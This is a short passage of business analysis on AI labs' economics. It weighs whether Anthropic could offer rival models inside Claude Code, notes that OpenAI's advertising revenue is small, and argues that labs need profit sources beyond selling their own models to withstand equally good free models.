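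Anthropic could remove that weakness by offering other companies' models in Claude Code and charging for the agent separately. Free models would then lower its costs, and it would have a real complement to sell. But it would also be helping its customers buy less Claude, which still brings in nearly all its revenue. OpenAI has gone further towards a business that could survive free models, but advertising is still only a few percent of its revenue. The products have so far worked well as ways to sell more of a lab's own models. To be protected against an equally good free model, a lab would need a main source of profit other than selling its model.
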